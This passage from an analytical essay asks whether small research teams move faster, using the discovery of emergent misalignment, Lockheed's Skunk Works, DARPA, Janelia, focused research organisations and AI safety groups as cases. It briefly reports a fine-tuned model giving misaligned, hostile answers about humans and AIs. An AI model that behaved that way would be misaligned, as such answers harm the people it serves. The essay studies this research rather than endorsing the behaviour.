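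In October 2005, the Gates Foundation announced it was moving away from breaking up large high schools. Its education leaders had concluded that better classroom teaching and help from the whole school district were more important first steps. Wainer tested only the claim about test scores, so his figures don't rule out other benefits of small schools.

Wainer and Zwerling could find the error because every school had a score, including the worst. Nobody has a similar ranking of safety teams, so the small teams at the bottom are missing from the comparison. The eleventh-grade result is also a reason for caution, because a large lab, like a large high school, can employ specialists that a group of four can't.

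Unlike a bad school, which harms its pupils, a failed safety project mostly costs a few months of salaries, so a funder might accept many failures for the sake of one important discovery. That is a good reason to fund risky projects, but not necessarily small teams. In the example with 100 researchers, dividing them into smaller teams didn't raise the expected number of discoveries, and it would do so only if small teams worked better or tried a wider range of ideas.

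### Seven ways to miss emergent misalignment

Betley has listed the points at which his team could have missed its discovery. Some depended on chance and others on the team's decisions.

| What might have happened instead | How much was luck? |
|---|---|
| The team publishes its self-awareness paper without further experiments | little; the team chose to strengthen the paper |
| It spends less time on those experiments and never returns to the insecure-code test | some; Betley was busy with other work for the first month |
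| Betley gives up when OpenAI rejects the training file | little; he kept cleaning the file |
| OpenAI's check is slightly stricter, leaving too few examples | a lot |
| Betley asks the model only about its code | a lot, though the study was about self-description |
| Sztyber-Betley doesn't suggest checking whether the model really is misaligned | some; Betley had to mention the odd rating first |
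| The model happens to give only ordinary answers | a lot |

In its final wording, the question about humans and AIs produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Betley doesn't remember the exact wording he used that evening, but he is sure he asked far fewer than 100 times. At a 5% rate, he would have had a 40% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. He would have needed 59 attempts for a 95% chance. Either he was lucky or his original wording produced misaligned answers more often.

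Betley concludes that the team was very lucky, though he wonders whether it also did some things right. A rough calculation seems to support his conclusion. If each of the seven steps had a 70% chance of going right, the chance that all seven did is 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

This kind of calculation makes almost any discovery look like a fluke, because it counts only the route the discoverers happened to take. Betley acknowledges that there were others. Someone else on the team might have asked the model whether it was aligned, or what it thought about humans. If there were five independent routes with an 8% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be about 35%. The real routes overlapped, since most of them needed OpenAI to accept the file, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 8%.

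Betley also infers that because his team nearly missed the effect, other researchers have probably come just as close to something interesting and missed it. Those near misses count as attempts too, and they are even harder to find than abandoned projects because the people involved don't know they missed anything.

### Can luck explain several successes?

Luck explains one discovery more easily than a series of them. Suppose 100 equally good teams each run nine projects, about the number of papers Evans's group put out in 2025, and each project has a 3% chance of a major result.

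| Major results from nine projects | Chance for one particular team | Chance that at least one of 100 teams does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 24% | almost 100% |
| 2 or more | 2.8% | 94% |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 0.009% | 0.9% |

Among 100 teams, it wouldn't be very surprising if one had two major results by luck, but three would be harder to attribute to luck. Evans's group has three only if emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and activation oracles all count as major. Activation oracles are a doubtful case because later fellows have criticized them.

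The table assumes that all teams are equally good. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 teams are better and succeed on 15% of their projects, while the other 90 succeed on 3%. Before any results are known, each team has a 10% chance of being one of the better ones. If a team has exactly one major result from nine projects, that chance rises only to 16%. With exactly three, it rises to 86%. One major result is therefore weak evidence that a team is unusually good, while three are fairly strong evidence.

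The group's output also covers several subjects. Papers by Evans or his staff appear under at least six agendas in the Arb Research review, including monitoring of written reasoning, situational awareness and training models to introspect. This makes it less likely that the group just kept publishing variations on one lucky find. But being listed in the review doesn't make a paper important, and Evans was among those who commented on the review's draft.

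The successes aren't independent either. A famous result attracts applicants, money and collaborators, and more people read the next paper. Some of the group's later success may therefore result from its earlier luck. That can't be the whole explanation, because Evans had already published well-known work, including TruthfulQA and the reversal curse, before emergent misalignment.

This suggests that chance played a large part in the discovery of emergent misalignment, but that something more lasting helped the group succeed repeatedly. That may have been the group's size, but Evans's judgement, his network of collaborators and the choice of a productive subject would all have the same effect, and a team under him inside a lab might have done as well.

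### Which teams, people and questions

Three kinds of selection could make small teams look faster than they are, and each needs a different correction.

**People remember the successful teams.** The 2026 observer who praised Evans's research taste started with techniques that Anthropic had used to test Claude Mythos Preview and traced them back to their origins. This is a reasonable way to learn how a technique reached a lab, but it can't show how often labs adopt outside work, because it leaves out the techniques that no lab adopted. Correcting for this would require starting with a list of teams or projects drawn up before anyone knew the results.

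**Able people may choose small teams.** A good researcher who dislikes meetings might join a group of three and would have been productive anywhere. Fellowships such as MATS, which accepts only about 5% of applicants, add to this effect. Selection can also work the other way, because labs pay well and hire some of the best people from small groups, including several of Owain Evans's former mentees. Researchers can correct for selection by comparing the same people in teams of different sizes, as Wu, Wang and James Evans did with authors in other sciences.

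**Small teams choose questions that suit them.** Truthful AI asks questions that a few people can test on a finished model with few resources. Most of the 18 small agendas in Arb Research's review are different. They include mathematical theories of agents, attempts to explain how minds form concepts, and work on AI systems that would accept correction. The "learning-theoretic agenda", for example, seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, both human and AI. It has an estimated three full-time equivalents, the same as Truthful AI, but nobody would expect it to produce an answer within weeks. If small size were enough to make research fast, these groups should be fast too. Comparing teams of different sizes that work on similar questions would correct for the choice of question.

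### Data that would test the effect of size

A good test would begin with a register of projects. Before running its first experiment, each team would enter its question, number of people, lead, employer and budget. It would later add the date of its first result and the date it published or gave up. Reviewers who didn't know the team's size could judge how important the finished work was. After a few years, someone could compare small and large teams, including the ones that failed.

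Major results are too rare to be a good measure for such a test. By the rule of thumb given earlier for comparing two rates, the study would need about 760 projects of each kind to tell a 3% success rate from a 6% one. A hundred small teams finishing two projects a year each would take nearly four years to produce that many. If the study measured promising pilots instead, it would need only about 84 projects of each kind to tell a 20% rate from a 40% one. Time to first result is more practical still, because every project that reaches a result adds a measurement rather than just a yes or no.

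Random assignment would deal with selection of both people and questions. A fellowship with 120 fellows could randomly divide them into 20 pairs and 20 groups of four, then randomly assign the research questions. A fair comparison would match each group of four with two pairs, since both use the same amount of labour. If around half the teams succeeded, a study of one cohort could reliably detect only a gap of about 45 percentage points between the two team sizes. Ten cohorts would bring that down to about 14 points. Mentors might also object, since few would want a lottery to decide how many people work on their project.

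Some useful records already exist. MATS staff, for example, could check how many of the fellows' mid-programme research plans led to a paper and how long each paper took. The plans would leave out ideas that fellows dropped in the first weeks, but they would include many projects that never became public.

Older lists of the field could also help, such as the review Arb Research has published every year since 2023. The review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 800 in 2025, but this doesn't measure the field's growth, because Arb Research also searched harder in 2025. Someone could take every small group in the 2023 edition and find out what it has produced since. This would include groups that have closed or changed direction, but not those that were already too obscure to be listed.

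## Can small fast research units be built on purpose?

Deliberate attempts to build a fast unit are somewhat better evidence than interviews with successful teams, which can't separate the conditions that mattered from those that didn't. The founders of these units stated their design, and other people then tried to copy it. When a copy keeps the rules but has a different leader or customer, comparing it with the original helps to show which of the three made the original work.

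### Lockheed's Skunk Works

In June 1943 the aircraft designer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson set up a small unit inside Lockheed to build a jet fighter for the US Army. He had wanted such a unit for some time because the growing company had put administrative departments between the people who designed aeroplanes and the people who built them. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay based on the memoirs of Johnson and his successor, Ben Rich, describes how he set it up. Lockheed's chairman approved the project but told Johnson to find his own staff and space. Johnson took 22 engineers he already trusted, bought out a local machine shop for its tools, set up his own purchasing department and put a circus tent over the site.

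He later wrote 14 rules for running such a unit. These bear most on speed:

- The manager has "practically complete control" of the programme and reports to someone near the top of the company, in the wording that Noise Between Stations' *Kelly Johnson’s Rules for Skunk Works* reproduces.
- The customer also has a small project office, with someone who can make a decision the same day.
- The staff is tiny by the industry's standards. Johnson put his teams at 10 to 25% of the normal size.
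- People write as few reports as possible.
- The customer pays on time, so that the contractor doesn't have to keep going to the bank.
- Pay doesn't depend on how many people someone supervises.

The pay rule in FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")* removes a common reason for teams to grow. Managers in Lockheed's main plant got raises for supervising more people, while Johnson gave raises to whoever supervised the fewest people.

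| Aircraft | Staff | Promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80, a jet fighter | 23 engineers, including Johnson; 128 people with the builders | 180 days | 143 days; first flight on 8 January 1944 |
| A larger version of the XP-80 | not recorded | not recorded | two aircraft in 132 days |
| U-2, a spy plane | 25 engineers, including Johnson; 81 people at the peak | first flight within eight months | finished in under nine months; first flight in August 1955 |

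The 143-day figure is well attested, and the US Air Force historian Waid also gives it in *History in Two*. The deadline is less certain. This Day in Aviation's *8 January 1944* agrees with Johnson that it was 180 days, but Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* says the team finished only seven days early, which implies 150. If the 143 days began on 8 June, as Johnson said, the aeroplane first flew about ten weeks after they ended.

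The formal contract arrived on 16 October 1943, day 130 on Johnson's count. By then the team had nearly finished the aeroplane, while a slower customer would still have been making it wait to start. The Army had given Johnson a letter of intent on the first afternoon, and Lockheed was willing to spend money based on that letter. Few non-profits could risk spending money before a formal contract arrived.

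Like Truthful AI, Johnson's team depended on something a larger organisation had already made. According to HistoryNet, the XP-80 would have had no power without a British engine. The Skunk Works was also small only by the standards of aircraft manufacturing. The XP-80 project had 128 people, more than ten times as many as a very small safety team.

### What happened to the copies

Johnson himself helped with an attempt to copy the Skunk Works for the Army's Cheyenne helicopter. Jack Real, who was to run the project, and six of his supervisors spent six months watching the Skunk Works operate. Within another six months, their purchasing department was larger than Johnson's whole engineering department, which was working on seven projects. The Army had ten test centres and bases involved, and 145 of its staff were on the programme when it cancelled the contract. For the U-2 and the later SR-71,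 the CIA and Air Force together never had more than six people.

The same thing happened with a stealth ship for the Navy. Lockheed gave the work to its struggling Ocean Division, and Rich sent six of his own people to lead it. The division added 85 administrators, and the Navy added 50 overseers. Rich had asked for radar specialists to have the final say over the design, since one badly shaped periscope could make the whole ship visible to radar, but the shipbuilders refused.

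Both copies had trained people and the right rules on paper, but they lacked a customer willing to let one person decide. Johnson and Rich had an obvious interest in blaming the customer, and a helicopter or a ship may need more supervision than a secret aeroplane. The JetStar, an earlier business jet, is a closer comparison. Fifty-five engineers designed the original in eight months, while a somewhat more complicated version for the Navy took 27 months. Six visitors inspected the original's mock-up, and 300 inspected the Navy's.

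One transplant did succeed. Lockheed's missile division was struggling with Agena, a rocket stage for launching satellites, and Johnson reorganised the project under its own engineer, Fred O'Green. The team cut quality control from 1,206 people to 69, made 350 drawings instead of a planned 3,900, and finished in nine months, half the scheduled time. Lockheed called Johnson in because things were going badly, so some improvement was likely whatever he did. Rich notes that the first twelve test firings failed and the thirteenth worked, "coincidentally or not".

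Johnson's brilliance can't explain all of the Skunk Works' success, because the F-117 stealth aircraft came after he retired. The idea came from Denys Overholser, a mathematician there who had found in a dense Russian paper a method for calculating radar reflections. Many of the unit's veterans hated the resulting design, and Johnson, by then a consultant, dismissed the calculations as "theoretical claptrap". Rich had the authority to back Overholser anyway. But Johnson had picked Rich and trained him for years, so the unit's new leader was not chosen at random.

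Authority explains more of this record than small size does. A manager who controls hiring can keep a team small, whereas the Navy project began with six people and couldn't stay that small. Johnson's reputation mattered mainly because it persuaded Lockheed and the government to give him control. They gave Rich less. Lockheed's executives insisted on a monitoring procedure for the F-117, and a team of civil servants came to inspect the programme. Lockheed Martin says the 14 rules are still in use, but Rich thought the old independence was doomed.

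Secrecy had also kept outsiders away, and one of the 14 rules strictly limits their access. A safety team can't protect itself like this if it wants other researchers to check and use its results.

### DARPA's temporary managers

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, puts individual programme managers in charge for a limited time. It has about a hundred of them, and most stay for three to five years. Each manager proposes a goal, chooses teams at universities and companies to pursue it, and can stop paying teams that miss their milestones. The managers have no laboratories of their own, so DARPA can end a line of work without having to close a laboratory.

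The ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet, shows how a funding agency can support a small team. DARPA, then called ARPA, hired the engineering firm BBN to build it. BBN's project leader, Frank Heart, wanted a few very good people who all understood the whole system. His programmers knew about hardware, and his hardware engineers could program. Skunk Works teams were about ten times as large as BBN's. BBN's contract began in January 1969, and its first network computer reached the University of California, Los Angeles, at the end of August.

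ARPA supplied the money and a customer with the authority to make decisions, but Heart chose to keep the team small. The agency's design doesn't guarantee small teams, and a single programme can involve many contractors and hundreds of people. Fixed terms give managers little time to expand their own power, but also mean that the person who understands a project best may leave before it ends.

Britain copied the model with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of ARIA's first programmes, Safeguarded AI, began under a single programme director, David Dalrymple, and aimed at mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems. Its £59 million budget is large for AI safety and pays for many teams, so the programme can't show whether one small group works faster under a strong manager.

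### Janelia's small laboratories

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) designed its Janelia campus, which opened in Virginia in 2006, around small laboratories. Most were to have no more than about six people, and their leaders were expected to do experiments themselves. HHMI paid for everything, so the leaders didn't apply for outside grants, but they also had no tenure. Specialists shared by the laboratories looked after equipment and animals.

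Eric Betzig, one of Janelia's first group leaders, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for microscopes that show details smaller than ordinary optics allow. He and his friend Harald Hess had built their prize-winning microscope in Hess's living room before Janelia opened. They were therefore already fast without the campus, and HHMI was good at recognising them.

Janelia also found that some work was too big for its small laboratories. It used a large project team and worked with Google to map about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, and published the map in 2020. The small groups could explore because a rich institute paid for their machines and support staff. No one has put the same scientists in larger groups to measure how much the small size helped. HHMI's endowment has spared Janelia the yearly search for money that a safety non-profit with one or two donors can't avoid.

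### Focused research organizations

The focused research organization (FRO), a more recent design dating from 2020, is a temporary non-profit that hires full-time scientists, engineers and managers to build one defined tool or dataset. It is meant for work that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, made the case for FROs in *Nature* in 2022. The article's opening, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, suggests a total of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. A typical goal would be to make a measurement ten times more precise.

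The idea grew out of a brain-mapping laboratory at MIT, where researchers kept noticing projects that needed a coordinated team but didn't suit academic careers. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs, and the first two, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, started that year. Convergent Research now lists ten in the United States. Most of them work on biology or the brain:

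- **E11 Bio** wants to make maps of a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.
- **Cultivarium** develops tools for working with more kinds of microorganism.
- **Parallel Squared Technology Institute** builds methods for analysing proteins on a large scale.
- **Forest Neurotech** is developing brain devices that use ultrasound.
- **Lean FRO** improves Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

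The others include projects on immune memory, ocean-based carbon removal and the faint structures that link galaxies. In April 2026, Convergent Research and ARIA launched two more in Britain. Meridial received an initial £14 million for a microscope that can follow the connections between neurons in living animals, and Echo Labs received £7 million to model ecosystems.

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) says a focused research organization (FRO) usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, a budget of $20 million to $50 million and a lifetime of three to seven years. Only the smallest FROs would count as very small teams, and the Federation of American Scientists accurately calls FRO teams "medium-sized". Even a $20 million budget is about twelve times the largest recorded figure for Truthful AI's main grant.

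FROs have produced some early technical results. Parallel Squared reported methods that let a protein analysis handle nearly 30 times as many samples at once. Mathematicians have widely adopted Lean, and AI systems that prove theorems now use it to check their work, though Lean predates its FRO. Forest Neurotech saved months by using another company's ultrasound chip instead of designing one.

No independent evaluation of FROs seems to exist. *Field Notes* is the founders' review of their own work, and although it is frank about management problems, it doesn't name an FRO that failed. The first FROs were only reaching the end of their planned lives in late 2025, at which point they have to find a permanent home for what they built. A scientist can get a better instrument in five years, but it may take another ten to find out whether it changes a field.

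### Trouble with milestones

Many of the first FROs copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical goals into contracts years in advance. Marblestone and Gamick found this too rigid, because a team often learns what to measure only after something fails. They now advise a fixed long-term aim, intermediate goals that can change, and short-term plans that the team revises several times a year. They also want some points where a team must decide whether to stop.

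Copying start-ups didn't work either. A company can track its progress by revenue or number of users, but a team that is still building a microscope has neither measure. Some founders, trained to run academic projects, also struggled to manage growing teams or release something imperfect. Convergent Research recommends executive coaches and managers with industry experience, which is sensible for a team of thirty but more than a team of three needs.

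These changes make FROs more flexible, but an FRO still needs a goal before it starts. Suppose Truthful AI had been an FRO in autumn 2024, with the goal of measuring how well models describe ten of their own habits. The hostile answers Betley found would have been a distraction from the eleventh-month milestone, and he would have needed someone's permission to spend the winter on them. An FRO could have been a good way to build a more reliable activation oracle once there was a working method, a test score to raise and researchers waiting to use the oracle.

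Starting at full size is also expensive if the basic idea may be wrong. Suppose ten proposed projects cost $35 million each, and only three are practical. Funding all ten costs $350 million. Spending $1.5 million to investigate each one first, and then funding the right three, costs $120 million. Marblestone and Gamick want more funding for such trials. For many experiments on language models, a $60 training run is enough of a trial.

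The US government is about to try the approach on a much larger scale. In May 2026 the NSF, its main funder of basic science outside medicine, announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams that receive money as they reach milestones. CPS-VO's *NSF Launches Tech Labs Initiative to Accelerate Breakthrough Research Beyond Academia* reports that FROs and Janelia inspired the scheme, originally called Tech Labs. *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation* (Smith, 2026) reports planning awards of up to $1.5 million and full awards of up to $50 million a year. The whole budget would support six labs for five years at the maximum full award.

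The NSF expects these teams to control their own hiring and make decisions "in days not weeks", much as Johnson demanded. His experience suggests that the NSF's own decisions need watching as closely as the teams'. A lab that can decide in two days may still have to wait for the agency to confirm that it has met a milestone.

So far, money and a well-chosen goal seem to explain more about FROs than small size does. It will soon be easier to judge how much they depend on particular leaders, because Marblestone will step down as Convergent Research's chief executive on 1 December 2026 and become an adviser, according to its *A mission control for frontier technology*.

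### Attempts in AI safety

Open Philanthropy's grant to set up Truthful AI was a deliberate attempt to build a small unit. It funded a group around Evans, much as HHMI funds people instead of projects. The design worked, but Evans was already unusually experienced, so a funder can't expect the same result from a lead with no track record.

Fellowships have produced founders as well as papers. MATS alumni helped start both Apollo Research and Timaeus, but neither stayed very small for long. Apollo grew to about 19 people, and Timaeus merged into a much better funded organisation. Growing groups hire managers and security staff, and Apollo needs both for companies to trust it with unreleased models. No published figures show whether either group became slower.

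Incubators try to make founding an organisation easier. Catalyze Impact, for example, helps people who want to start a safety non-profit find a co-founder, advice and a first donor. That can shorten the time before research begins, but an incubator can't give a new team authority over anyone else or the research taste that takes years to develop. An incubator also chooses which founders to support, so even if its teams did well, that would not show how much its help contributed.

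Convergent Research and ARIA ran a stricter version. Their open call, which included mathematics for safe AI among its subjects, drew nearly 100 applications. Five teams got a six-month residency, and one idea they worked on was computer hardware that could help enforce rules on AI. The residency produced two focused research organisations (FROs), Meridial and Echo Labs, neither of which is about AI safety. It worked as a trial stage should, stopping most projects before they cost £10 million.

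LawZero looks much like an FRO, though it doesn't call itself one. It has nearly $30 million and one defined thing to build, its "Scientist AI". Its leader, Yoshua Bengio, has enough prestige to raise more money. LawZero's size is less likely to matter, since a hard engineering goal can keep 15 people busy for years.

Governments have also tried to build such units. In June 2023 Britain appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million. He reported directly to the prime minister, an arrangement close to Johnson's first rule. Political backing and money got the taskforce started quickly, and within five months it had recruited researchers and was presenting tests of AI models at an international summit. It then became the institute now called UK AISI, which has grown to well over a hundred people. Its size lets it do things the first team couldn't,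 such as maintain testing software for the whole field, but any small-team advantage it still has must come from the groups inside it.

The clearest failure is OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, announced in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. By December the team had published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had famous leaders, a defined goal and a promise of more resources than any outside group had, but other people in the company still controlled the computers.
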